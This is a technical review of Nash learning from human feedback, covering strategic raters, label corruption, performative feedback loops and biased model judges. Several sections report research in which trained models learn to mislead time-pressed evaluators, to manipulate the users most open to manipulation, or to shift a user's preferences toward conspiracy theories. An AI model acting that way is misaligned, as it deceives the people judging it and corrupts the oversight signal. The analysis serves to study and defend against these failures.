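### The cost of honesty and the median remedy

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k of the achievable welfare in the worst case. With ten raters, it may achieve only a tenth of the best policy's welfare. Their proof turns an election into a training problem by giving each response its own feature, so that the raters' weights can express any ranking and Gibbard's results apply. The worst case for randomised methods resembles the example with 100 raters, because each rater has a different favourite but values the same second choice almost as highly.

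This loss carries over to NLHF because the argument applies to any method that turns preferences into a policy. It uses linear rewards only to represent the rankings. In the worst case, the unregularised Nash solution would avoid the loss by selecting the shared second choice, but it is not strategyproof.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the limit by restricting which policies are possible and accepting a small remaining incentive to lie. Their method estimates each rater's feature weights separately, with a margin of uncertainty. It takes the median weight for each feature, then selects the policy with the best worst-case reward given the uncertainty. A rater whose weight is already above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating.

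The restriction is that the developer must be able to adjust the policy's average score on each feature independently. If the features were brevity and detail, the model would have to be able to maximise both at once. When this holds and the developer knows the reported weights exactly, the best policy raises every feature with a positive median weight and lowers every feature with a negative one. Raters are then in effect voting yes or no on each feature, and honesty is the best choice in a vote between two options. Independent adjustment is hard to achieve with real text, where improving one quality often makes another worse.

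Errors in estimating the weights bring back a small incentive to lie. The bound on a rater's possible gain falls with √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per rater, so quadrupling each rater's labels halves the bound. The bound on lost welfare has one term that falls with √(d/k), where k is the number of raters, and another that grows with k√(d/n). If the number of raters doubles, each rater must provide four times as many labels to keep the second term from growing, which makes the total number of labels eight times as large.

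The first term also depends on a lemma that treats the median weight as close to the average when there are many raters. The approximation fails if opinions are skewed. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3. The average is +0.6, but the median stays at −1 however many raters take part. The policy then lowers a feature that it should raise to maximise average reward.

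NLHF has no feature weights, so this remedy does not transfer directly. Taking the median of raters' yes-or-no answers for each pair would give the majority's choice, as in Potthoff's rule, which loses its protection with more than three responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other preference models and non-linear rewards to future work.

### Payments, weights and corrupted labels

A developer could also use money to make lying unprofitable. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several proposals for RLHF, often based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges people for the loss their reports cause others. In the example with two raters, the first rater gains 1/4 by lying and the other loses 1/2, so a charge of 1/2 would leave the first rater worse off for lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many real applications. Such payments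 would be especially difficult in NLHF, because the charges depend on how much raters value each response, and the labels record only which one they selected.

A bonus for agreeing with other raters would be easier to run, but it rewards people for predicting the majority. If 60% of raters prefer A and everyone knows this, every rater can earn the bonus by choosing A, which would raise A's measured win rate from 0.60 to 1. The disagreement that NLHF is meant to represent would then disappear from the data.

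Another approach gives more weight to raters who seem accurate. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Hao and Duan study raters who give feedback one after another, and their method adjusts the raters' weights over time to identify the most accurate rater and reward honesty. This makes sense when labels have a correct answer, but on matters of taste the developer may end up measuring agreement with the majority rather than accuracy.

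Weighting raters by how often they agree with the majority would reduce the liars' influence in the first example. Honest raters agree with the majority on two of the three pairs, while those who falsely report BAC agree on only one. But anyone who honestly held that ranking would lose the same amount of weight. In the colour example, where nobody lied, blue supporters agree with the majority on all three pairs and red supporters on one. Weighting people by these rates would raise blue's win rate over red from 60% to 82%.

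Research on corrupted labels makes no assumption about motives. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite work by Mandal and colleagues in which an adversary can alter a fixed fraction of the samples, including the responses. They also cite studies in which the adversary only flips labels. The win-rate bound gives a similar guarantee for NLHF. If at most a share ε of the labels for each pair is false, the policy loses at most ε in win rate. Strategic raters may do less damage than this because they pursue their own preferences rather than the worst outcome for everyone else.

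The guarantee is much weaker if the false labels are concentrated. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 labels, ten for each of 1,000 prompts. A group that controls 1% of the labels could supply every label for ten prompts if its members can choose what to work on. Assigning prompts at random and limiting how many labels one person can give per prompt would prevent most of this. If a preference model generalises from those ten prompts to similar ones, though, a few concentrated false labels could also affect its predictions for the similar prompts.

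### Motive and information

Most of these results are theorems about what raters could gain, and they don't show how often raters try to steer the model. Paid raters may have little reason to, because their pay normally doesn't depend on how the model turns out and they may never use it. One rater also has very little influence. In the cycle with 1,000 raters who each judge every pair, a single lie raises the share of the liar's favourite by about 0.07 percentage points.

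Raters also lack the information they would need to steer the model. A rater who sees a few pairs doesn't know whether the responses form a cycle, or in which direction. Suppose the cycle in the first example ran the other way, so that B beat A, A beat C and C beat B, each still two thirds of the time. If 10% of raters told the same lie, C's share would rise from 33% to 44%, and the liars would be worse off. For a single rater, the gain in one direction and the loss in the other are almost equal. If there are only two possible responses, a rater always does best by answering honestly. The rater who ruins the policy in the example of Kleine Buening and colleagues also has to know what everyone else values.

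These arguments apply less well to raters who care about the result and can coordinate. For example, experts with strong views on a policy question might label many related prompts, and contractors might discuss their answers with each other. If a developer collects labels during training, raters can also estimate roughly how often the current policy gives each kind of answer from the responses they see, which helps them work out which false labels would move the model in the direction they want.

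Public platforms where anyone can compare chatbots attract voters with clearer motives. A company's employees or supporters could try to recognise its model's answers and always vote for them, without knowing anything about cycles or margins. As with tired raters who always pick the longer answer, these votes would overturn a 55% majority against the model if they made up just over 9% of the total. This matters for NLHF only if a developer trains on those votes. Hiding the models' names helps only while voters cannot recognise a model by its style.

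## Raters whose judgement the model can influence

Strategic raters deliberately misreport their preferences, but sincere raters can also give distorted labels if a response affects how they judge it. The response can mislead them about its quality, as when a confident tone hides a factual error. It can flatter or persuade them, so that they like it while reading but not a week later. It can also have a lasting effect on their preferences.

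A developer can distinguish these effects by asking the raters again. If the response misled them, they change their verdict once someone points out the error. If it charmed them, they change it after some time. If it changed their preferences, they keep their verdict even after a delay and knowing the facts.

The mathematics of NLHF still holds when misleading or charming text sways raters. The effect depends only on the two responses being compared, so each pair still has one fixed preference probability, and Nash-MD still converges. But the preference matrix then reflects raters' immediate reactions, which may differ from their considered views. Lasting changes in raters' judgement are a bigger problem, because the matrix then depends on the model's earlier outputs.

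### What a persuasive response does to the game

Suppose only 30% of raters would prefer a manipulative response, M, to a given rival if they had the facts and time to think. If a share q of the other 70% are persuaded to prefer M, its measured win rate is 0.3 + 0.7q, which exceeds one half when q is above 2/7, or about 29%. If the same holds against every rival, M is the Condorcet winner and the unregularised equilibrium puts all its probability on M. The model then always gives a response that 70% of raters would, on reflection, reject in favour of any alternative. The arithmetic is the same as for tired raters who always pick the longer answer, but shorter sessions would not help here, because rested raters can be persuaded too.

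Mixing responses gives no protection, because M wins more than half of its comparisons with each rival and so also wins more than half against any mixture of them. If several manipulative responses each beat every honest one, the equilibrium may mix the manipulative responses, but it never includes an honest one.

The model will always give M unless some other response beats it. Raters see two responses side by side, so the other response could point out M's error. Suppose a rebuttal, R, beats M 60% of the time but loses to a plain honest answer, H, 55% of the time, because a rebuttal is tedious when there is nothing to rebut. If M beats H 51% of the time, the three form a cycle, and the unregularised equilibrium gives H 62.5% of the time, M 31% and R 6%. The model would still give the manipulative response almost a third of the time, even though raters usually prefer the rebuttal to it.

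### How far the penalty helps

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy helps most when that policy rarely gives manipulative responses. Suppose it gives M once in 1,000 answers, and raters are evenly split between any two of the other responses. We can then treat the other responses as one and use the formula for two responses.

| Share of other raters won over (q) | M's win rate | M's share, τ = 0.1 | M's share, τ = 0.008 |
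|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.11% | 0.35% |
| 36% | 0.55 | 0.17% | 34% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.45% | over 99.9% |

At τ = 0.008, the penalty keeps M rare only if M wins by a small margin. Raising the penalty to 0.1 keeps M below half a per cent in every row, but it also reduces the influence of honest majorities.

Even the stronger penalty fails if the developer makes each newly trained policy the reference for the next round. With τ = 0.1 and a win rate of 0.65, every round multiplies the odds of M by about 4.5. After five rounds, M makes up 64% of the model's answers.

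### Evidence that responses can sway the people judging them

Earlier work on reward-based training suggests that raters are fairly easy to mislead. Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training made a model better at convincing time-pressed evaluators that its answers were correct, without making them correct more often. Chen and colleagues cite two other 2024 studies, in which Hosking and colleagues found that people overestimated how factual assertive responses were, and Sharma and colleagues found that people preferred responses that agreed with them.

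Flattery should matter most when users rate their own conversations, since a contractor rating a reply to someone else's prompt is not the person being flattered. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* cites a 2025 paper by Williams and colleagues in which models trained on user feedback learned to identify and manipulate the small fraction of users most vulnerable to manipulation. NLHF could have the same problem because each prompt has its own preference matrix. If vulnerable users write recognisable prompts, they may supply most of the labels for those prompts, where other users' resistance to manipulation has no effect.

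The most detailed recent evidence on persuasion concerns opinions and donations, not ratings of responses. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then chatted with an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

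Elite competitive debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. The debaters included four world champions and had spent an average of eight paid hours researching the issues. They later practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

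Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked with an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. M's win rate would be 64% if it won over other raters at the AI model's rate, and 47% to 54% if it did so at the human persuaders' rates. These win rates are only a rough guide, because the participants were giving opinions on policy rather than judging responses, the researchers had instructed the models to persuade, and some people might have changed sides anyway.

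The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Of the study's measures, these ratings are the closest to the judgements of quality that NLHF uses.

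Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (correlation 0.05). If raters judge responses in the same way, a policy could win more comparisons by adding claims without checking them. However, the experiment limited length and speed together, so it does not isolate the effect of the claims.

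The evidence is less clear on whether models are more persuasive when they tailor messages to the individual. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, while an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects.

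Most of the persuasion in the 2026 experiments wore off. When 2,782 participants rated the same positions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable four and a half months later. A label collected straight after a conversation would therefore mostly reflect a passing effect. The study leaves open whether repeated conversations would make the effect last or grow.

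### When the matrix depends on the policy

If the effects last, a model in wide use changes the people who will judge the next one. The preference matrix then depends on the policy π that people have been using, so we can write it as P^π. Retraining on fresh labels produces the equilibrium of P^π, which may be a new policy that changes people's preferences again. A policy is self-consistent if it is an equilibrium of the matrix it induces, so that retraining on that matrix can leave it unchanged.

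If the set of responses is finite and the matrix changes continuously with the policy, at least one self-consistent policy exists. The regularised equilibrium changes continuously with the matrix, so retraining is a continuous map from the set of policies to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map leaves at least one policy unchanged. Without the penalty, a matrix can have several equilibria, but they form a convex set, so Kakutani's version of the theorem still guarantees a self-consistent policy.

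A self-consistent policy may not exist if raters' preferences jump as the policy changes. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time when the model gives A in at most half of its answers, but only 40% of the time when it gives A more often. Retraining a policy that gives A at most half the time then produces one that gives A more than half the time, and vice versa, so no policy reproduces itself.

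Several policies can also be self-consistent at once. Suppose people come to like what they are used to, so that P(A ≻ B) rises steadily from 0.45 when the model never gives A to 0.55 when it always does. With τ = 0.008 and a reference policy that treats A and B equally, three policies are self-consistent. They give A 0.2%, 50% and 99.8% of the time. The even split is unstable. If the model starts by giving A 51% of the time, five rounds of retraining raise that share to 99.7%, although raters initially had almost no preference between the two.

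Familiarity could have this effect even if it mattered less. At τ = 0.008, more than one policy is self-consistent whenever always seeing A, rather than never seeing it, raises A's win rate by more than 3.2 percentage points.

Retraining can also fail to settle when only one policy is self-consistent. If people tire of what they are used to, the previous example is reversed, and P(A ≻ B) falls from 0.55 to 0.45 as A becomes more common. The only self-consistent policy is then to give A and B equally often. But a developer who retrains fully after each change in taste overshoots this even split by more each time, until the model alternates between almost always giving A and almost never giving it. Small updates on fresh judgements would settle at the even split, provided that tastes adjust about as fast as the policy.

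The earlier bound on how far an error moves the regularised equilibrium gives a condition that rules out these problems. Suppose that changing the policy by an L1 distance D changes each preference probability by at most L·D. Retraining then changes the next policy by at most (L/τ)·D. If L is less than τ, successive policies get closer together and converge to the only self-consistent one.

D is at most 2, so at τ = 0.008 this condition requires every preference probability to move by less than 1.6 percentage points, whatever policy people have been using. To detect a shift of that size at two standard errors, a developer would need about 15,600 labels for a single pair, half from people who had used the model and half from people who had not.

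### What performative prediction adds

Researchers have studied similar feedback loops since 2020 under the name performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data that later versions learn from. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, call a model performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produces. A self-consistent policy is the counterpart of a performatively stable model in the preference game.

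Earlier convergence results in this field require conditions similar to L < τ. The loss function must be strongly curved, meaning that the loss rises quickly as errors grow, and the data must change only slightly when the model changes. In the preference game, the curvature comes from the penalty. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (2025) lists similar conditions for games with several learners. Without such conditions, a stable model may not exist, and even if one does, there may be no known efficient algorithm for finding it.

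Farina and Perdomo avoid these conditions by letting the developer choose at random from a series of models, each trained on data that the previous ones influenced. If the method that produces the series has vanishing regret, meaning that over time it does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight, the random choice is approximately stable however the models influence the data.

Their argument extends to the preference game. Each policy ties with itself, so vanishing regret means that no fixed rival would have won, on average, much more than half of its comparisons with the deployed policies. Each comparison is judged by raters whom the deployed policy had influenced. The guarantee covers a random choice among the separately deployed models, but not a single model that mixes all their answers, because that model would influence raters in its own way.

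Stability also guarantees less than NLHF's max-min objective. In the familiarity example, a model that almost always gives A is self-consistent, and so is one that almost always gives B. Raters prefer the answers of whichever model they are used to about 55% of the time. The guarantee that no rival beats the policy therefore holds only for raters whose judgement that policy has shaped.

Farina and Perdomo contrast stability with performative optimality, which compares models by how well each performs on its own data. In the preference game, that comparison cannot distinguish between policies because every policy ties with itself.

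### Which preferences should count

Another option is to let each player anticipate how its choice will change the data. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes stable equilibria, in which players treat the current data as fixed, from Nash equilibria, in which they account for their own influence on it. The paper describes Nash equilibria as arguably more informative, although they are harder to compute. If the data are human preferences, however, a player that accounts for its influence can gain by changing what people want.

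*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this incentive with a user called Bob. Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it did, he would come to want them. The system's first attempt to influence him scores −100 by his original preferences, and later attempts score 100 each by his new ones. A system that plans more than two steps ahead and maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

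Using Bob's initial preferences throughout would protect him in this case, but it would also keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started out as one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing. They also point out that people may judge the influence differently when the same mathematics comes with a different story. The matrix alone therefore can't show whether a change in preferences was manipulation or learning.

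NLHF faces a similar choice between live judgements, which include any preferences the model has changed, and a frozen preference model, which keeps the old ones. When raters judge single responses, each update treats the matrix as fixed, so training does not directly reward the policy for changing how people will judge later responses. Preferences can still drift towards whatever the model produces, as the familiarity example shows. If raters judge whole conversations at the end, training does reward persuasion during the conversation.

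### Risk-sensitive preference games

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proposes a version of NLHF that makes policies avoid bad outcomes as well as seek a high average win rate. Suppose one response wins 55% of the time against each of the opponent's responses, while another wins 80% of the time against half of them and 30% against the other half. Both average 55%, so ordinary NLHF treats them alike. A player who cares only about the worst half of outcomes values the first at 55% and the second at 30%.

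The same approach can guard against poor results for particular groups of raters or types of prompt. If risk aversion is not too strong relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the regularised game keeps a unique equilibrium and the proposed algorithm converges to it quickly.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset of safe and unsafe responses. A language model judged which response was better, and another model scored harm. A response counted as a win only if it was both preferred and safer. On the worst eighth of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive version won 37.1% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the same training method without risk aversion. On the worst eighth of prompts involving severe harm, the figures were 60.9% and 57.2%.

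The paper calls the overall results "unambiguous", but these figures come from only 100 samples, and the reported spreads for the first comparison are 9.5 and 12.3 points. On the worst quarter of prompts, the best version gained an average of 5.0 points across four types of prompt. The other four versions gained between 0.2 and 2.0, and each did worse than the ordinary method on at least one type.

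Risk aversion of this kind does not prevent a player from choosing a response that consistently persuades people. If M wins 65% of the time against every rival, its worst result is also 65%, so a risk-averse player will choose it as readily as a risk-neutral one.

Looking at raters by group helps only if some group resists M's influence. If one group prefers M just 30% of the time, a method that gives extra weight to the least satisfied group will penalise M heavily. But people whom M has won over rate it highly, so the method does not identify them as a group that M has served badly. There may also be no resistant group. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups they examined.

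The method also assumes that the population of raters is fixed. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* acknowledges that a deployed model can change who uses it, what they ask and who evaluates the answers, and calls extending the method to performative prediction the most important applied direction for future work. Without this extension, the method's guarantees cover uncertainty in a fixed set of preferences but not changes that the policy itself causes.

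## When a learned model stands in for the raters

Developers rarely have people judge every response a policy generates during training. They usually train a model on stored human labels and use it to fill in the preference matrix, or they prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, defines the preference probability as the chance that the "oracle" behind the dataset prefers one answer to another, a definition that fits both a crowd of people and another model.

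### What a frozen model keeps and what it adds

A frozen preference model avoids several problems with live raters. Its predictions stay the same throughout training, unaffected by fatigue, the policy's influence, or a wish to steer the outcome. But it reproduces whatever was in the human labels it was trained on. If tired raters picked the longer answer, or a group of raters lied about one comparison, the model will predict the same choices for similar responses.

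The model also makes mistakes. Suppose the labels differ from people's considered preferences by at most ε₁, and the model's predictions differ from the labels by at most ε₂. By the earlier bound, the unregularised policy is then guaranteed to win at least 1/2 − ε₁ − ε₂ of comparisons against the best rival.

A model's average accuracy gives little idea of the damage, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the model overrates. Suppose people are evenly split on every pair, but the model gives each response an error e(y), so that its preference probability is 1/2 + e(y) − e(y'). The regularised equilibrium is then

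π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(e(y)/τ).

If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s across the reference policy's responses, the model's estimate of the trained policy's win rate against the reference policy is s²/τ above one half. With s at two percentage points and τ = 0.008, the estimate is 55%, while people would still be evenly split.

### The original summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on summaries of Reddit posts. They prompted a three-billion-parameter language model to pick the better of two summaries and trained it on 92,820 human comparisons. This preference model agreed with human labels about 78% of the time on a high-confidence test set, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. Neither figure measures accuracy on close comparisons, where a small error can reverse the predicted majority.

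The training formula is incomplete as printed because it always puts the preferred summary first, which lets a model minimise the loss by choosing the first summary every time. Such a model would also score 100% on the paper's accuracy formula. The 78% figure therefore implies that the researchers prevented this, either by building antisymmetry into the model or by varying the order.

All the policies started from the same supervised model and trained for 10,000 steps. That model was also the reference policy. The Nash policies used τ = 0.008 and trained against different opponents. In Nash-MD, a number β sets the opponent's position between the current policy (β = 0) and the reference policy (β = 1). The researchers also trained an RLHF baseline against the reward model.

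"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" compares the results by using PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google model, to judge which summary was better. Each win rate below comes from 2,000 comparisons and has a margin of error of up to 2.3 points.

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the reference policy | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
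| β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| β = 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Reference policy (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

RLHF beat the reference policy 99.0% of the time. The four versions of Nash-EMA won between 32.0% and 51.0% against RLHF. The policy with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others. The paper reports that β = 0.25 and β = 0.375 also outperform the remaining models, but the leads of β = 0.25 over RLHF and self-play are within the margin of error. The full results also contain a cycle of the kind that near-ties produce by chance: RLHF beats self-play, self-play beats one of the Nash-EMA policies, and that policy beats RLHF, each with 51% of the vote.

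The policy trained only against the reference policy did worst. Munos and colleagues suggest "preference hacking", meaning that it may have overfitted to the preference model's judgements of this one opponent. Their other results show a simpler problem, which is that training had not found a best response to the reference policy. A best response would have scored at least as high against the reference policy as any other policy, but even by the regularised preference used in training, this policy scored 93.3% and self-play scored 98.1%.

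Self-play scored 74.1% against RLHF when judged by the regularised training preference, but 48.9% when judged by PaLM 2. Part of the gap may come from the regularisation penalty, which the first figure includes. The first figure also relies on the model that the self-play policy had trained against, whereas RLHF had trained against a different one.

Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that one method is better. The two methods relied on different learned models, and the researchers did not fully tune each method. They also acknowledge that human judgements would have been the ideal test.

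The experiment shows that the algorithm can find policies that win under a judge it did not train against. The experiment can't test the assumptions about people, because PaLM 2 would give the same verdicts whether or not the original raters were tired, insincere or swayed by the layout. If those raters favoured confident summaries for bad reasons and PaLM 2 also favours them, the bias would raise the measured win rate. Detecting that bias would take new judgements from people under better conditions.

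### Does a preference model depend on its training data?

Munos and colleagues argue that a preference model, unlike a reward model, essentially does not depend on which responses were in its training data. It takes both responses as input and, with unlimited labels, learns the share of raters who chose each one, however often the pair appears.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* limits the claim to "perfect representations". With finite data or an approximate model, the model's accuracy depends on how many labels the developer has for similar pairs. The claim also covers only prompts and responses that can occur in the data, and training may lead the policy to produce responses that can't.

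Even a perfect model can stand in for the raters only if they judge a pair of responses the same way whatever else they have seen. Otherwise, the model learns an average over the circumstances in which they judged the pair. The policy that generates the responses can change the mix of those circumstances.

Suppose raters prefer a short answer to a long one 56% of the time in batches of mostly long answers, but 46% of the time in batches of mostly short ones. If 80% of the labels come from the first kind of batch, the model learns that raters prefer the short answer 54% of the time. If only 20% do, it learns 48%, and the unregularised policy switches from the short answer to the long one. A developer can check whether the surrounding responses affect preferences by asking raters to judge the same pairs among responses from an old policy and then among responses from a new one.

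In practice, a preference model may also behave much like a reward model. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* examined PairRM, an openly available model whose score for each response depends on the response it is compared with. The closest Bradley-Terry fit differed from PairRM's preference probabilities by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and 1.4% of triples were cyclic, compared with 25% for coin flips. The difference can still matter when the penalty is weak. At τ = 0.008, a 3.1-point shift in a choice between two responses multiplies the odds by almost 50. These figures don't show whether the departures from Bradley-Terry reflect human preferences or PairRM's mistakes.

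### How style and slates sway model judges

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether model judges are easier to distract when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. They used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, they recorded which answer a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The rewriting reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those based on separate scores.

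Some of the reversals may have been reasonable, since MT-Bench has no objective measure of quality and a rewrite could improve an answer. A second test avoided this by asking judges only whether responses followed formatting rules that a program could check. When both responses followed every rule, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared ties in only 2% to 7%. Coarse scores are harder to flip, but that doesn't fully explain the advantage of separate scoring. When the researchers made a rule-breaking response more assertive, separate scoring still reliably identified the better response, while pairwise accuracy fell sharply.

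For NLHF, a 35% reversal rate could be enough to change the winner. Suppose a response loses 70% of its comparisons, and an assertive tone reverses 35% of those losses without costing it any wins. Its win rate rises from 30% to 54.5%. If this holds against every rival, the unregularised policy will always give the assertive version. At a 9% reversal rate, the response would still lose most comparisons, winning only 36%. A developer who scores responses separately, though, gives up part of what NLHF was meant to represent, because one judge's scores can never form a cycle.

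Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether model judges satisfy slate independence. They had two Llama 3 models rank responses A, B and C, then replaced C with D and checked whether the order of A and B reversed.

| Judge | Reversals when C or D came last | Reversals when C or D came first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 7.1% | 13.5% |

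A and B kept the same positions in each test, so moving them cannot explain the reversals. But the appendix doesn't report any judge ranking the same slate twice, so some of the reversals may be random. The test also doesn't distinguish attraction or compromise from other effects of the third response.

### Position bias and cycles in model judges

Model judges differ greatly in how much the order of the responses affects them. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench and showed them each pair in both orders. The win rate of one position differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. These are net figures, so a judge that favours the first response on some questions and the second on others could look unbiased.

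The direction of a model's position bias can change between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But *BayesJudge* (2026) found that on SummEval, a benchmark of summaries, the same model chose the second position in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second in both orders 794 times and the first once. A correction estimated on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that position bias is strongest when two responses are close in quality, which is also when it can most easily reverse a majority.

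Cycles follow a similar pattern. Tripathi and colleagues found them in 10.8% of cases with the smaller Llama model and 7.6% with the larger one, even though they varied the order of the responses. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were generally more common when the competing models were closer in ability. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced more cycles regardless of how close the models were, which the paper attributes to its inability to tell the responses apart. Cycles like these are poor evidence that human preferences are cyclic, but NLHF would still learn to mix its answers because of them.

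### What averaging both orders corrects

The usual remedy for position bias is to run the judge on each pair twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time, and average the two verdicts. As with human raters, this restores antisymmetry however biased the judge is, because every verdict for one response is a verdict against the other.

It doesn't restore the original margins, and the uneven shrinkage described earlier matters more for a strongly biased model than for people. *BayesJudge* estimates Claude Haiku 4.5's bias at 2.35. On the log-odds scale, a bias of that size would shrink a preference of 0.60 to 0.53 and one of 0.90 to 0.73. If A beats B with probability 0.90, B beats C with probability 0.60, and C beats A with probability 0.60, this shrinkage would raise C's share of the unregularised equilibrium from 67% to 78%.

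Averaging over both orders also doesn't change a judge's preferences about content. Tripathi and colleagues combined both orders in their pairwise tests and still found the 35% reversal rate. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier findings that model judges unfairly favour their own text, and perhaps any text that seems familiar to them. *DIAL* therefore treats correcting for order and matching human preferences as separate steps, and the second step needs human comparisons.

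A prompted judge can also hide how divided people are. If it always picks the same response from a pair, the matrix entry is zero or one, even when people would split 55 to 45. If its verdict changes with the order of the responses, averaging over both orders gives exactly one half, whatever share of people prefers each response.

### Which judges current Nash-style methods use

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) re-implemented Direct Nash Optimization. This method repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, has a stronger model rate them, and trains on the resulting pairs. In the main experiments, GPT-4o rated five responses from the policy and one of its own in a single query, with its own always listed last. GPT-4o also judged the final results and was one of the two opponents.

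After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. Using Llama 3.1 70B as the rater instead of GPT-4o gave 62% of that gain. The smaller gain is a reason to doubt that the full gain reflects better answers, although GPT-4o may be a more accurate rater. Tsai and colleagues cite Li and colleagues, who showed that judges favour models trained on data from the same judge, with an average leakage score of about 24%. Tsai and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran each experiment only once.

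The rating step also removes cycles, because all the pairs for a prompt come from one set of scores. Tsai and colleagues note that the theoretical version's guarantees do not carry over to the practical algorithm.

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* trains policies to allow for errors in the learned preference matrix. During training, an adversary may alter the preference probabilities within a fixed budget, and the policy maximises its worst-case result. Policies trained this way on PairRM's preferences for summaries beat ordinary Nash-MD in five of six tests with outside model judges, winning 58% to 73% of comparisons. The sixth test was a statistical tie.

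This protects against small errors better than against a strong shared bias. The budget limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the altered and learned probabilities, and the summarisation experiment used budgets of 0.01 and 0.05. If an assertive tone had raised a response's win rate from 30% to 54.5%, undoing that for a single pair would require a divergence of about 0.12. A bias this strong on every pair would therefore put people's true preferences outside the range that the policy guards against.

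None of these experiments collected fresh human judgements during training. Munos and colleagues describe a version with live raters but used a learned model in their tests. Tsai and colleagues obtained new ratings in every round, but from models. They also say that Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, a 2025 method, uses an openly available preference model. The experiments on the risk-sensitive preference game discussed earlier also used model judges.

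A developer could use the learned model for most of the training and occasionally ask people to compare the current policy's responses with the reference policy's. With 1,000 human comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points. That is small enough to detect the five-point gap in the earlier example, where the model estimated a 55% win rate and people were evenly split.
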